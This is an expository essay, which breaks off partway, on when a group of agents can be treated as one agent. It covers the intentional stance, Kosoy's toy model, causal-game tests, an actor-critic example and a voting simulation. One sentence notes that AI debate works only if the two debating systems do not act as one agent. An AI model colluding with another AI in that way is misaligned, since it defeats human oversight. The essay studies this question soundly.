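# Hierarchical agency: when a group of agents can be treated as a single agent

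## What it means to treat a group of agents as one agent

In hierarchical agency, agents make up larger agents. People make up a firm, officials and citizens make up a state, and cells make up an animal. An observer can often describe both the parts and the whole as having aims and acting on them. Philosophers, economists, biologists and AI researchers have all studied such arrangements and asked when a group of agents amounts to one agent with beliefs and goals of its own.

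One possible answer is that parts that share beliefs produce a higher agent. The higher agent does not represent itself as made of parts, much as one layer of a computer network hides the layers below it. This answer combines several claims, and separating them requires some terminology.

### Agents, beliefs and goals

An agent, in this literature, is a system that acts on beliefs in pursuit of goals. A belief is an estimate of how things stand, and theorists usually write it as a probability. A goal is a preference among outcomes. To express how much better one outcome is than another, theorists attach a number to each, its utility. The textbook ideal is the expected utility maximiser, an agent that chooses the act with the highest average utility under its probabilities. For an act $a$ and possible states of the world $s$, that average is

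$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that the agent gives to state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of doing $a$ when $s$ is the case.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to launch a product. It gives strong demand a probability of 0.3. Launching is worth 100 to the firm if demand is strong and −20 if demand is weak, and doing nothing is worth 0. Launching has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−20) = 16, so the firm launches. The arithmetic would be the same for one trader as for a company of four thousand people, so the formula is easy to apply to groups, but we can't use it to determine whether a given group should be treated as one agent.

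Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed in neuroscience, does not separate beliefs from goals. It holds that a brain constantly predicts its own sensory inputs. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems in Prague, used the example of a cup of tea in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). If the brain predicts a cup in the hand and the hand is empty, it can remove the error by revising the prediction, or by working out where the muscles would be if the prediction were true and moving them there. A goal is then a prediction that the agent acts to make true. Some predictions have to resist revision. Kulveit's example is body temperature, where evolution fixed the expectation; otherwise a cold animal would learn to expect to be cold. By his account, most neuroscientists now accept that brains predict their inputs,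 but whether the same machinery also produces action is still disputed.

A subagent is an agent that is part of a larger agent. A superagent is a group of agents that can usefully be described as an agent itself. The terms are relative, so a department can be both a subagent of its company and a superagent with respect to its staff. Neither term implies that an agent is strong or weak. Kulveit gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which is a superagent with respect to its members but has only a little agency.

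### Three ways of predicting a system

That definition depends on what "usefully" means, and most of this literature explains it with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the energy through its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player works from the program and assumes that every part does its job. From the intentional stance, the player ignores circuits and code, attributes to the machine certain information (where the pieces stand) and certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces), and asks what the most rational move would be.

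Dennett observed that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design, which left only the intentional stance. Predictions from this stance fail if the system is badly designed for its goal, or if the predictor is wrong about its goals or information, and ordinarily only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. Taking the intentional stance does not commit anyone to a view about what the machine is really like inside. The same person can, without contradiction, treat the computer as a rational opponent when playing it, as a program when improving it, and as wiring when repairing it. Some may object that the computer does not really have beliefs. Dennett replied that his definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system explains and predicts what it does, as it does for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole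 and cheese at another.

Kulveit turned this into a working definition of an agent as a system whose description from the intentional stance is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, and a physical description would be far longer. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), which he wrote as a dialogue with Anthropic's language model Claude, he applied the same standard to groups. He admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain what separates a real superagent from agents who happen to be in the same place, and proposed asking, case by case, whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. Claude supplied three cases, and Kulveit accepted the distinction they illustrated.

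The first example is a crowd in a shopping centre. The physical stance works fairly well here, because people squeezing through a doorway flow in regular ways. The intentional stance also works well when applied to each shopper, but it is almost useless for the crowd as a whole, because the crowd has no goal. When a fire alarm sends everyone towards the exits, an onlooker could say that the crowd wants to leave, but this adds nothing to what we can already predict from each shopper's desire to leave.

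By contrast, assuming that an ant colony aims to survive, grow and protect its queen may predict a good deal with little effort, while working up from encounters between individual ants is laborious. In his paper, Dennett expected the intentional stance to work where natural selection had shaped a creature to respond appropriately to its surroundings. If selection has shaped colonies as well as ants, the same reasoning applies to the colony.

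Everyday speech about corporations is close to the intentional stance. Analysts say that a company believes a market will shrink and wants to get out of it, and they often predict its next move without knowing who is on its board. The stance also works for individual employees. Corporations are therefore a central case for Kulveit, who is interested in systems where at least two layers are worth describing as agents at once.

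### From a society of mind to a scale-free theory

The idea that a single mind might be a group is much older than these discussions. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) described intelligence as built out of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. If something like this is right, a person is already a superagent. There is then also no privileged level at which to locate agency, as Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). Many doubt this. A commenter on Kulveit's dialogue objected that Minsky's picture has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that one can model a mind as a set of agents without the model being very useful. The objection is fair by the standard Kulveit himself chose, under which the parts of a mind count as subagents only if treating them as agents is useful.

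Kulveit complains that nobody has good mathematics for the relation between a composite agent and its parts. In its 2022 announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which he co-founded, described nearly all of game theory as "horizontal" because it covers agents at the same level, such as two firms or two countries. The group wanted a "vertical" counterpart for the relation between levels. By 2024 Kulveit had three requirements for such a formalism.

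A theory of hierarchical agency has to use the same type of object at every level. If the agents at the lower level vote and the vote yields a contract, the theory has started with agents and ended with something else, so we cannot apply it again one level up. Kulveit calls a theory that meets this requirement scale-free. The requirement is hard to meet. A person may fit well into a productive team while her drive to eat does not, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a fully recursive theory would have to allow any agent to split into arbitrarily many subagents while still recovering the original agent from them.

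The formalism also has to be expressive enough to describe real situations, especially conflict between layers. Kulveit's favourite example is the cult. Something has gone wrong between a cult and its members, who lose agency as the cult gains it. Yet the members approve of what they are doing, and a description in terms of utility functions would show them and the cult in near-perfect agreement. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, members can do more because they belong to it. The formalism has to distinguish the cult from the family, because that difference is most of what people care about in such groups.

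Finally, the objects have to be agents, in the sense that they represent beliefs and goals. Kulveit finds Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, insufficient here because they represent what an agent can do but not what it wants. A formalism without goals can't express that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

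Existing theories each miss something. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, covers only the upward direction, from the members to the group. Models of a market and its traders cover both directions, but their traders can do little except buy and sell, while people in a real organisation also advise, persuade and sabotage one another. Kulveit is drawn to active inference because it expresses everything as roughly one type of object, a belief, which brings it closer to meeting the requirement of sameness.

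Kulveit compares the situation with the state of knowledge before John von Neumann and others created game theory. People already understood a good deal about conflict and cooperation, but that understanding was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics, and few readers of those books would have expected mathematics to help. Kulveit suspects that our understanding of firms, states, organisms and divided minds now has similar gaps, and that these gaps share a structure. The comparison is a good reason to look for that structure but weak evidence that it exists, because it picks out, with hindsight, a case where scattered intuitions did turn out to share one. One commenter on the dialogue warned against assuming that agents and subagents interact in the same way, since in physics the rules that govern small parts and large wholes can differ completely.

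Kulveit's motive is AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. Training may leave a system with several drives, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and the people it serves also have conflicting desires. Kulveit told Filan that without a theory of how a composite ought to settle such conflicts, the outcome is very unclear, and any outcome will count as aligned with *something*. A commenter on the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement put the priority elsewhere, arguing that the problem between developers and a single AI is vastly harder than the problems between any other pair of parties.

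### "Hierarchical" or "coalitional"

In 2025, Richard Ngo, who had recently left OpenAI for independent research, also called for a scale-free theory. He expects the right theory of agency to apply to a person's inner parts, a person, a company and a country because he sees so many similarities between them. His earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests, though it grants that this becomes less plausible for the simplest parts. It gives the United States as a large-scale example, a coalition of states that has been balancing states' rights against central power since its founding.

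Ngo dislikes the word "hierarchical". In a note under Kulveit's dialogue, he argued that a theory can be hierarchical without being scale-free. For example, a theory whose three layers each do something different is hierarchical, but nothing in it repeats from one level to the next. Coalitions, by contrast, typically divide into smaller coalitions, as an alliance of countries divides into countries and those into provinces. Ngo does not mention that the word can also suggest control. In *scaling alignment*, the AI research organisation Softmax uses "hierarchy" to mean that something on top gives orders to something below. Kulveit does not use the word this way, as the Tea Appreciation Society example shows.

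"Coalitional" also has a drawback, because it suggests members who had interests before they agreed to join, which is true of the American states but not of liver cells. It is clearer to use "hierarchical agency" for the whole subject and "coalitional agency" for Ngo's proposal, in which subagents compete and cooperate under agreed procedures.

### The claim in four parts

The answer that began with shared beliefs now separates into four statements:

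1. Shared beliefs bind the parts into a whole.
2. The whole has goals of its own.
3. The whole does not represent itself as composed of parts.
4. The new layer has an explanatory standing of its own, so that it accounts for something a description of the parts leaves out.

Writers give different accounts of what binds a group into one agent. *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (2025) cites work on "public beliefs" and an "imagined we", in which a belief held in common overrides and drives what each individual thinks. But every shopper in a shopping centre may believe that the doors close at six without this making the crowd any more of an agent. Either the belief must be shared in some special way, or something other than belief binds the group. Softmax proposes a shared goal, the flourishing of the group, while Ngo proposes procedures that each member has reason to follow. Jørgensen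 and colleagues offer a market of buyers and sellers as a possible collective agent, although its members have different objectives.

The claim that a group has its own goals can mean that its goals differ from each member's or, more strongly, that they also aren't a simple sum or average of the members' goals. Suppose three members of a committee want budgets of 10, 20 and 60, and the committee settles on 30. The committee's goal differs from each member's, but it is just their average, so it is the group's own only in the weaker sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), drawing on Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on group agents, suggests that a fully automated corporation might have representations and motives that differ from those of its constituents, which requires only the weaker sense. Softmax makes the stronger claim about cells and organisms, saying that the "we" of the cells becomes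 an "I" whose goals are not a simple sum of theirs.

Whether the whole represents its parts is a separate question. A corporation can have clear goals while knowing exactly who works for it, through its payroll and organisation chart. Kulveit's requirements even presuppose such knowledge in some cases, since a corporation that wants more loyal employees must represent its employees somehow. The claim that a whole does not represent itself as composed of parts can also be trivially true. If an ant colony has no self-model, meaning no part of its picture of the world stands for the colony itself, then it does not represent itself as composed simply because it does not represent itself at all. The claim becomes interesting when the whole has a self-model that shows one undivided thing.

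Dennett's stance does not give a group explanatory standing. A chess player treats the computer as rational because the alternatives are too much work, and an observer with unlimited patience and computing power could do without the stance. Similarly, a programmer can send a message over a network without knowing which cables will carry it, but this convenience doesn't settle whether the upper layer explains anything that the cables do not. A corporation would have explanatory standing if it explained events that no set of facts about individual employees explains, and that could turn out to be the case even though the corporation has records on all of them.

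## Tests for whether a group is one agent

We must decide whether a group is an agent before we can check whether it has goals of its own or a picture of itself. The loosest test is whether it is useful to take the intentional stance towards the group, which means predicting its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a stricter test of whether some belief and some goal would make the group's actual choice the best one available. The most exact test requires a causal model of the members and a causal model of the whole group to agree even when someone interferes with the system.

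### Usefulness

Jan Kulveit's criterion compares two ways of predicting what a group will do. An observer can take the intentional stance towards each member and work out what happens when they interact, or take it once, towards the group as a whole. The group counts as an agent if the second method predicts better, or predicts about as well with much less work. A journalist who knows nobody in a ministry may find the second method both easier and more accurate, while an insider who knows everyone may find it easier but less accurate. Kulveit doesn't specify how much accuracy an observer can give up to save effort, so it is unclear whether the insider should count the ministry as an agent.

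Whether to treat a group as one agent also depends on what the observer wants to know. *A Phylogeny of Agents* uses the example of a firm staffed entirely by AI systems. An observer could describe the firm as a market of ideas and goods, as a system that predicts its own inputs, or as a black box that maximises utility. The black-box description might be good enough for an investor, but a manager who has to divide computing time between teams would probably learn more from the market description.

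One could try to make the test exact by measuring description length. Laurent Orseau and others proposed that a system is an agent if an observer can compress its behaviour by stating an objective. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, found two faults in this proposal. First, if a system only ever chooses between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress. Second, the proposal considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent, because the rock behaves exactly like something that wanted to stop the water.

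### Whether a mind is a group

The criterion also applies to the parts of a person's mind. In the comments on his dialogue, Kulveit wrote that he expects the first artificial general intelligence to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. That remark prompted the objection, reported earlier, that modelling a mind as many agents is not very useful. The commenter expected the parts of an early general AI to have different capabilities and tendencies, but not to be much like agents either. He allowed that the metaphor might lead to a really useful analysis, but thought it an inefficient direction.

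Kulveit's own grounds in the dialogue were that people differ in their internal architecture. He thinks some have an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, whereas he aims for an arrangement in which his desires trust the whole. Many readers will recognise this description, but Kulveit offers no case where modelling a person as subagents predicts their behaviour better than modelling them as a single agent.

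Part of the disagreement is about the word "agent". In *The Agents of the Mind*, the opening section of his book, Minsky requires the parts of a mind to have no thoughts or feelings of their own, since otherwise the explanation would be circular. Parts like that are not subagents in Kulveit's sense. The same ambiguity affects the evidence from brain science. Jenann Ismael's *Saving the Baby* (2006) reports growing support in parts of cognitive science for the view that the mind is many autonomous subsystems without central supervision. Dennett, whose version of this view she discusses, compares the mind to a termite colony, which looks purposeful from outside although nothing inside coordinates it. On that picture the intentional stance works for the whole, but the support for decentralised minds is not support for parts with beliefs and goals, such as Kulveit's subagents.

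Subagents are useful in some narrower cases. *Why Subagents?* describes someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom when she has pepperoni, and mushroom to pepperoni when she has mushroom, so she never trades. No utility function over toppings describes her, because she would trade for whichever topping it ranked higher, or not mind trading if it ranked them equal. Two subagents reproduce her behaviour if one prefers pepperoni, the other prefers mushroom, and each can veto a trade. *Sequence introduction*, which opens a series on multi-agent models of mind, calls the single-agent picture of a person a leaky abstraction, meaning a simplification that does not always hide the details it is supposed to hide. The commenter's objection seems right about minds in general, where nobody has shown that subagents predict better, but weaker about particular conflicts of this kind.

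### Kosoy's toy model

Kosoy was not entirely convinced that hierarchy is the right frame, but she thought the question of when a system of agents counts as one agent was worth answering. It would also simplify alignment if the parts of a person together counted as one agent, because designers of AI systems could then perhaps treat the person as one agent and stop worrying about the parts. She described her model as extremely simplistic.

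It has four parts: the set $D$ of decisions an agent can make, the set $W$ of possible worlds, the set $O$ of outcomes, and the outcome process $G$, which takes a decision and a world and returns a probability for each outcome. For a gardener, the decisions might be to water or not to water, the worlds might be rain and drought, and $G$ would give the chance that the plants survive in each of the four combinations.

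Now suppose that the agent makes the decision $d^*$. An observer looks for a belief $\zeta$, which assigns probabilities to the worlds and may assign different ones for different decisions, and a utility function $u$ over outcomes. Together these give every decision an expected value:

$$V(d)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\zeta(d),\;o\sim G(d,w)}\big[u(o)\big]$$

The observer may ascribe the belief and the utility function to the agent if $V(d^*)$ is strictly higher than $V(d)$ for every other decision $d$. If ties were allowed, every choice would pass, because any choice is consistent with an agent that is indifferent to everything.

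To extend the model to groups, Kosoy treats any set $A$ of agents as a single candidate. Its decisions are all the combinations of its members' decisions. Its worlds are all the combinations of the original worlds with the decisions of everyone outside the set:

$$D_A=\prod_{i\in A}D_i \qquad\qquad W_A=\prod_{i\notin A}D_i\times W$$

From one player's point of view, the other players are part of the world. Adding them to the set makes them part of the candidate agent instead.

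Her example has two players, who each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip. There is only one original world, and the outcome is the resulting pair of faces. Suppose both players choose the coin flip.

Each of the two has intent when tested alone. Kosoy suggests thinking of them as playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the faces match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 wants a match and believes that player 2 will show the opposite face whenever she settles on one. Choosing heads or tails is then worth 0 to her, while flipping the coin is worth ½ because player 2 cannot predict how it will land. Flipping is her only best choice, so she passes the test. Player 2, who wants a mismatch, passes too if we suppose a belief that player 1 will match any face player 2 settles on. For any pair of settled choices, one of these beliefs must be wrong, but the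 test does not require ascribed beliefs to be true.

As a pair, they fail. The pair has no one outside it whose behaviour could depend on what it does, so there is nothing left to have beliefs about, and only the utilities remain. If $u(HT)$ is the pair's utility when player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails, and so on, then two coin flips are worth

$$V(\text{coin},\text{coin})=\tfrac14\big[u(HH)+u(HT)+u(TH)+u(TT)\big]$$

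The expected utility of the two flips is an average of the utilities of the possible pairs of faces, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Whatever utilities we choose, at least one fixed pair is therefore at least as good as the flips, and the flips are never the only best choice.

We can also see this geometrically. A joint choice produces a probability for each of the four outcomes, and all possible sets of four such probabilities fill a tetrahedron, with one certain outcome at each corner. Expected utility is an average weighted by these probabilities. Choosing a utility function therefore amounts to choosing a direction, and the best joint choice is the one whose point lies farthest in that direction. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Kosoy's condition for cases with a single world is that the decision's point must be an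 exposed point of the convex hull, meaning that in some direction it lies farther out than everything else in the shape. In a tetrahedron only the corners qualify. The nine joint choices lie as follows:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails | Player 2: coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | corner | corner | middle of an edge |
| Player 1: tails | corner | corner | middle of an edge |
| Player 1: coin | middle of an edge | middle of an edge | centre |

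The four pairs in which neither player flips pass, and the other five fail. For example, if player 1 flips while player 2 shows heads, the result lies halfway between two corners, and no direction makes a halfway point the farthest.

The same picture explains why a single player can pass by flipping a coin. If player 1 thought that player 2 would behave the same way whatever she did, her coin flip would lie halfway between heads and tails, and she would fail too. But she believes that player 2 reacts to her, which shifts the points for heads and tails so that the coin flip no longer lies on the line between them and the three points form a triangle. A pair could gain intent in the same way from an outside opponent. If a third person were trying to guess both faces, the pair's best defence might be for each member to flip a coin.

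### Is Kosoy's test too permissive?

The definition too easily counts all four settled pairs of choices as showing collective intent. Two strangers in different cities who both happen to choose heads have collective intent under the definition, because a utility function that gives 1 to two heads and 0 to everything else makes their joint choice the only best one. Neither needs to care what the other does. If they had chosen heads and tails, a different utility function would have made that pair the only best choice.

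The same problem arises whenever there is one world and every joint decision leads with certainty to a different outcome, because every joint decision then passes the test. By this test, the shoppers in a shopping centre have collective intent as long as none of them decides anything by chance. Additional worlds make the test even easier to pass, since the observer can invent a separate belief for each decision, including the belief that anything else would have ended in disaster. The test does exclude groups whose joint behaviour is random for no reason outside the group, but this has little to do with what separates a crowd from a colony.

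This problem has the same source as the one with the rock in the pipe. Kosoy's test uses only one decision, and an observer can fit a goal to one decision after the fact. One remedy would be to allow only simple goals and plausible beliefs. Kosoy thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents. Another remedy is to change the circumstances and see whether the same goal still fits.

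### Agents that adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition because it will change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe does not fit, since it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

The smallest example Kenton and colleagues give is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it goes left. A thermostat does not adapt like this. If an engineer turned the heater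 into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold rooms. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. An ant colony with fixed habits might likewise count as an agent only together with the natural selection that shaped it.

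Stating this exactly requires a model that contains both causes and choices, such as the causal games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). An ordinary causal model consists of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted the questions such models can answer into three levels: what can be inferred about one variable from observing another, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. Game theory deals with decision-makers who respond to one another, but usually leaves questions about interventions implicit. A causal game adds two kinds of variable to a causal model: decision variables, which have no fixed rule until an agent picks one, and utility variables, which record the payoffs.

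Hammond and colleagues also attach a second variable to each of these, its mechanism, which sets how the first variable depends on its causes. In the mouse's case, the mechanisms include the chance of slipping, the usual place of the cheese, and the mouse's policy. Arrows between mechanisms show which policies adapt to what. These arrows can form loops, since each player's best policy may depend on another player's policy. The solutions of such a loop are the game's equilibria, the combinations of policies in which each player's policy is a rational response to the others.

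### When two models agree

Jørgensen and colleagues build their definition of a collective agent on this, starting with single agents. They fix a utility function and a notion of rationality, such as best response, under which an agent picks a policy with the highest expected utility given the other agents' policies. A mechanism is then an agent if it responds rationally to that utility function in every setting of the other mechanisms. By this definition even the rock is an agent, one that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings.

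The step from members to group uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. It needs two translations. One, $\tau$, turns values in the detailed model into values in the simple model. The other, $\omega$, turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

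$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\,;\,y\big)=P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*\,;\,\omega(y)\big)$$

where $V$ and $V^*$ stand for the variables of the two models. In words, we can intervene among the members and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the whole, and we get the same answer. If there are several equilibria, the two models must agree on all of them. A group of agents is a collective agent if such an abstraction replaces the group with one variable that is itself an agent.

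Jørgensen and colleagues used this to solve a puzzle about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor optimizes only its score from the critic, and the critic optimizes only the accuracy of its predictions, so neither optimizes reward itself. Yet the system as a whole plainly seems to pursue reward.

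The puzzle matters because researchers use causal diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. As Kenton and colleagues report, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that a reasonable-looking diagram, with the critic as the only agent, wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct diagram has two agents, and that a coarser diagram with a single reward-seeking agent is also accurate and shows the incentive. They did not explain why the coarser diagram is legitimate.

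Suppose that one state brings a reward with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and that action 1 leads to the better state with probability 0.6 and action 0 with probability 0.3. An accurate critic predicts 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for action 1 and 0.38 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. An agent that maximised reward directly would make the same calculation and the same choice. If the probability that action 1 leads to the better state drops to 0.1, the critic's prediction for it falls to 0.26, and both the actor and the reward maximiser switch to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for every setting of the rewards and of the effects of actions, so the single agent is a valid abstraction of the pair.

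The proof does not cover damage to the critic. Someone who corrupted the critic's predictions could make the actor choose actions that earn less reward, and the one-agent model has no variable for that corruption. The pair is therefore one agent only with respect to changes outside it.

### Who passes the causal test

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. If none of the mechanisms behind a high-level variable responds to anything, that variable is not a non-trivial agent. A heap of rocks, for example, does not qualify. The result assumes that the translation does not merge different inputs to the variable, because merging can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a stall always sells umbrellas on wet days and sunglasses on dry ones. If the records omit the weather, a change in climate will make the stall appear to have changed its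 policy. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind could help with AI debate, a safety scheme in which two AI systems argue against each other, and which works only if the two do not act as one agent.

Groups whose members do respond are harder to judge. Even two agents with identical goals can fail to meet the definition. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1, and both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 and 1. Two agents who best-respond to each other can also get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model has two equilibria and the simple model has one, so the abstraction fails.

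In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues try a different notion of rationality, which they call first-mover rationality, where each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Each now expects the other to follow it to 1, so both choose 1 and the pair passes. The agents' goals are the same as before, but they reason differently about each other, and the new reasoning works only if each has accurate beliefs about what the other wants. This gives some support to the idea that beliefs bind parts into a whole, although these beliefs are about the other members, not the world in general.

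Kenton and colleagues applied their method for finding agents to a human and a robot with the same utility function, and it assigned all the decisions to one agent. They call this a mistake and trace it to a broken assumption. It is less obviously a mistake under hierarchical agency, where a group can be treated as a single agent.

Two strangers can easily satisfy this definition. Suppose one shopper buys whatever bread suits her, another buys whatever milk suits him, and neither affects the other. A single agent whose utility is the sum of theirs would make the same purchases at any prices. The shoppers cannot get stuck in a bad equilibrium because they do not interact. The definition therefore accepts a crowd of independent shoppers but can reject a pair of partners. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast a well-organised team with a random assortment of individuals going their own ways, but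 their definition does not by itself distinguish the two. The obvious objection is that describing the two shoppers as one agent saves no work, but this objection relies on the informal criterion.

### Countries that vote

Exact agreement between models is rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group comes to it. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

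$$U_{ci}=a_{ci}\,q_c-b_{ci}\,q_c^2-d_{ci}\,Q_W^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q_W$ is the world total. The citizen gains from some pollution at home, gains less from each further unit, and suffers from the total. The simple model forgets the citizens and gives each country one utility function of the same form, with its own numbers $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$. A country that maximises this function settles on

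$$q_c=\frac{A_c}{2B_c}-\frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q_W$$

The experimenters then lowered the citizens' appetite for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 of these interventions to translate each one into a change in the countries' utility functions. On 500 new interventions, they compared the pollution that the country model predicted with the pollution that the citizens' votes produced. Their baseline was a forecast that ignored the intervention. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

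| Voting rule | Error of baseline | Error of country model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting each citizen's best choice, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Jørgensen and colleagues call this rule unrealistic and use it as a check. The country's goal under the rule is the sum of its citizens' goals, and that sum has exactly the form of the country's utility, so the abstraction is perfect by construction and the missing 5% is estimation error. Under the median rule, where the middle vote wins, the country behaves nearly like a single agent. This result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it in advance.

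Under the last rule, each country draws one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants. Here the country model predicts worse than the baseline. This is partly noise, since no model can predict a random draw, and even the baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other rules. The simulation is presented as a proof of concept, and its percentages may not be a valid scale of agency elsewhere.

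Jørgensen and colleagues did not run a more troubling variation, in which each country has one permanent dictator. The country model would be exact again, with the dictator's utility function as the country's, and the country would be a perfect collective agent even though 199 of its 200 citizens contributed nothing. They accept this kind of consequence by taking what they call a black-box approach, in which only the group's behaviour counts, and they do not claim to capture everything in the philosophical concept of agency. *Explaining Collective Agency* argues against treating collective agents as black boxes. A dictatorship and a parliament can make identical decisions, so anyone who thinks that only the parliament is a group agent has to examine how each one reaches them.

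### One committee, three tests

Consider again the three committee members who want budgets of 10, 20 and 60. Each writes down a figure.

A committee that draws one of the figures from a hat fails all three tests. A supplier who treats the committee as one agent can predict only the odds of each figure. Under Kosoy's test, the draw is an average of three options that each give one budget for certain, so no utility function makes the draw the only best choice. And an agent with a single preferred budget, which is how the voting study modelled its countries, would choose that budget rather than draw lots.

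The tests can give different results when a committee adopts the middle of its members' preferred budgets. If three members want 10, 20 and 60, the budget is 20. A supplier who has seen the committee choose 20 for years can expect 20 again without knowing who sits on it, so she can usefully treat the committee as one agent that wants 20. That description is less useful to a lobbyist who wants a larger budget, because it doesn't show which member he should persuade. If he persuades the member who wants 10 to want 50, the budget rises to 50, but persuading the member who wants 60 to want 100 leaves it at 20.

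In Kosoy's model, the result depends on what we record as the outcome. If the outcome is the budget, the committee fails because its actual figures were not the only best choice: 5, 20 and 60 would also have led to 20. That seems a poor reason to deny that a committee is an agent. If the outcome includes each member's figure, the committee passes, but it would pass with any three figures, even ones the members had picked without thinking. We could instead require only a single best outcome, not a single best decision, as the geometric version of the test does. The committee would then pass, but again it would do so with any three figures.

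Under the causal test, the committee's own goal is the median of its members' preferred budgets. The committee passes the test exactly, because no matter how the members' preferences change, it chooses what an agent with that goal would choose. This holds only if members write down their true preferences even when doing so makes no difference. If they only best-respond, three votes of 60 are also an equilibrium, since no member can change the median alone. The one-agent model has no counterpart to this equilibrium. The members don't need to share any belief about what the money is for.

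For the lobbyist, the committee passes the causal test but fails the test of usefulness. The causal model gets his case right because its translation resets the committee's goal from 20 to 50 when the first member changes her mind. This translation requires information about all three members, just as the neural network in the voting study took the change to each of the 1,000 citizens as input. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how complicated a translation may be, leaving any limit to depend on the context. The lobbyist would need a limit, because a description he can use only after interviewing every member does not save him any interviews.

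## How a group comes to hold a belief

The committee in the last example behaved like a single agent, although its members shared no belief about what the money was for. This counts against the idea that shared beliefs make a group into a single agent, unless "sharing a belief" means something other than agreeing. People use the phrase in quite different ways.

### Three ways to share a belief

Suppose that all five directors of a company believe a rival is about to fail. Each may have read it in the same newspaper and told nobody. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying a group thinks something only ever means that all or most of its members think it. On his view, the working class is determined to resist a law if all or most workers are. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, objects that this view would make it arbitrary to count the board as one more believer. Any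 two directors who agree would have as good a claim to be counted, and five directors make up 26 groups of two or more.

Now suppose the chair reads the newspaper report aloud at a meeting. Everyone knows what it says, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end, which makes its contents common knowledge. Many philosophers think people need something like this before they can act together. On Michael Bratman's account, as Pettit summarises it, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends this because both do, and all of this is openly known between them.

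Finally, the board may pass a resolution stating that the rival is about to fail, and the company may cut its prices in response, even though most of the directors privately doubt it. The company then holds the belief because of its procedures.

### Common knowledge and Aumann's theorem

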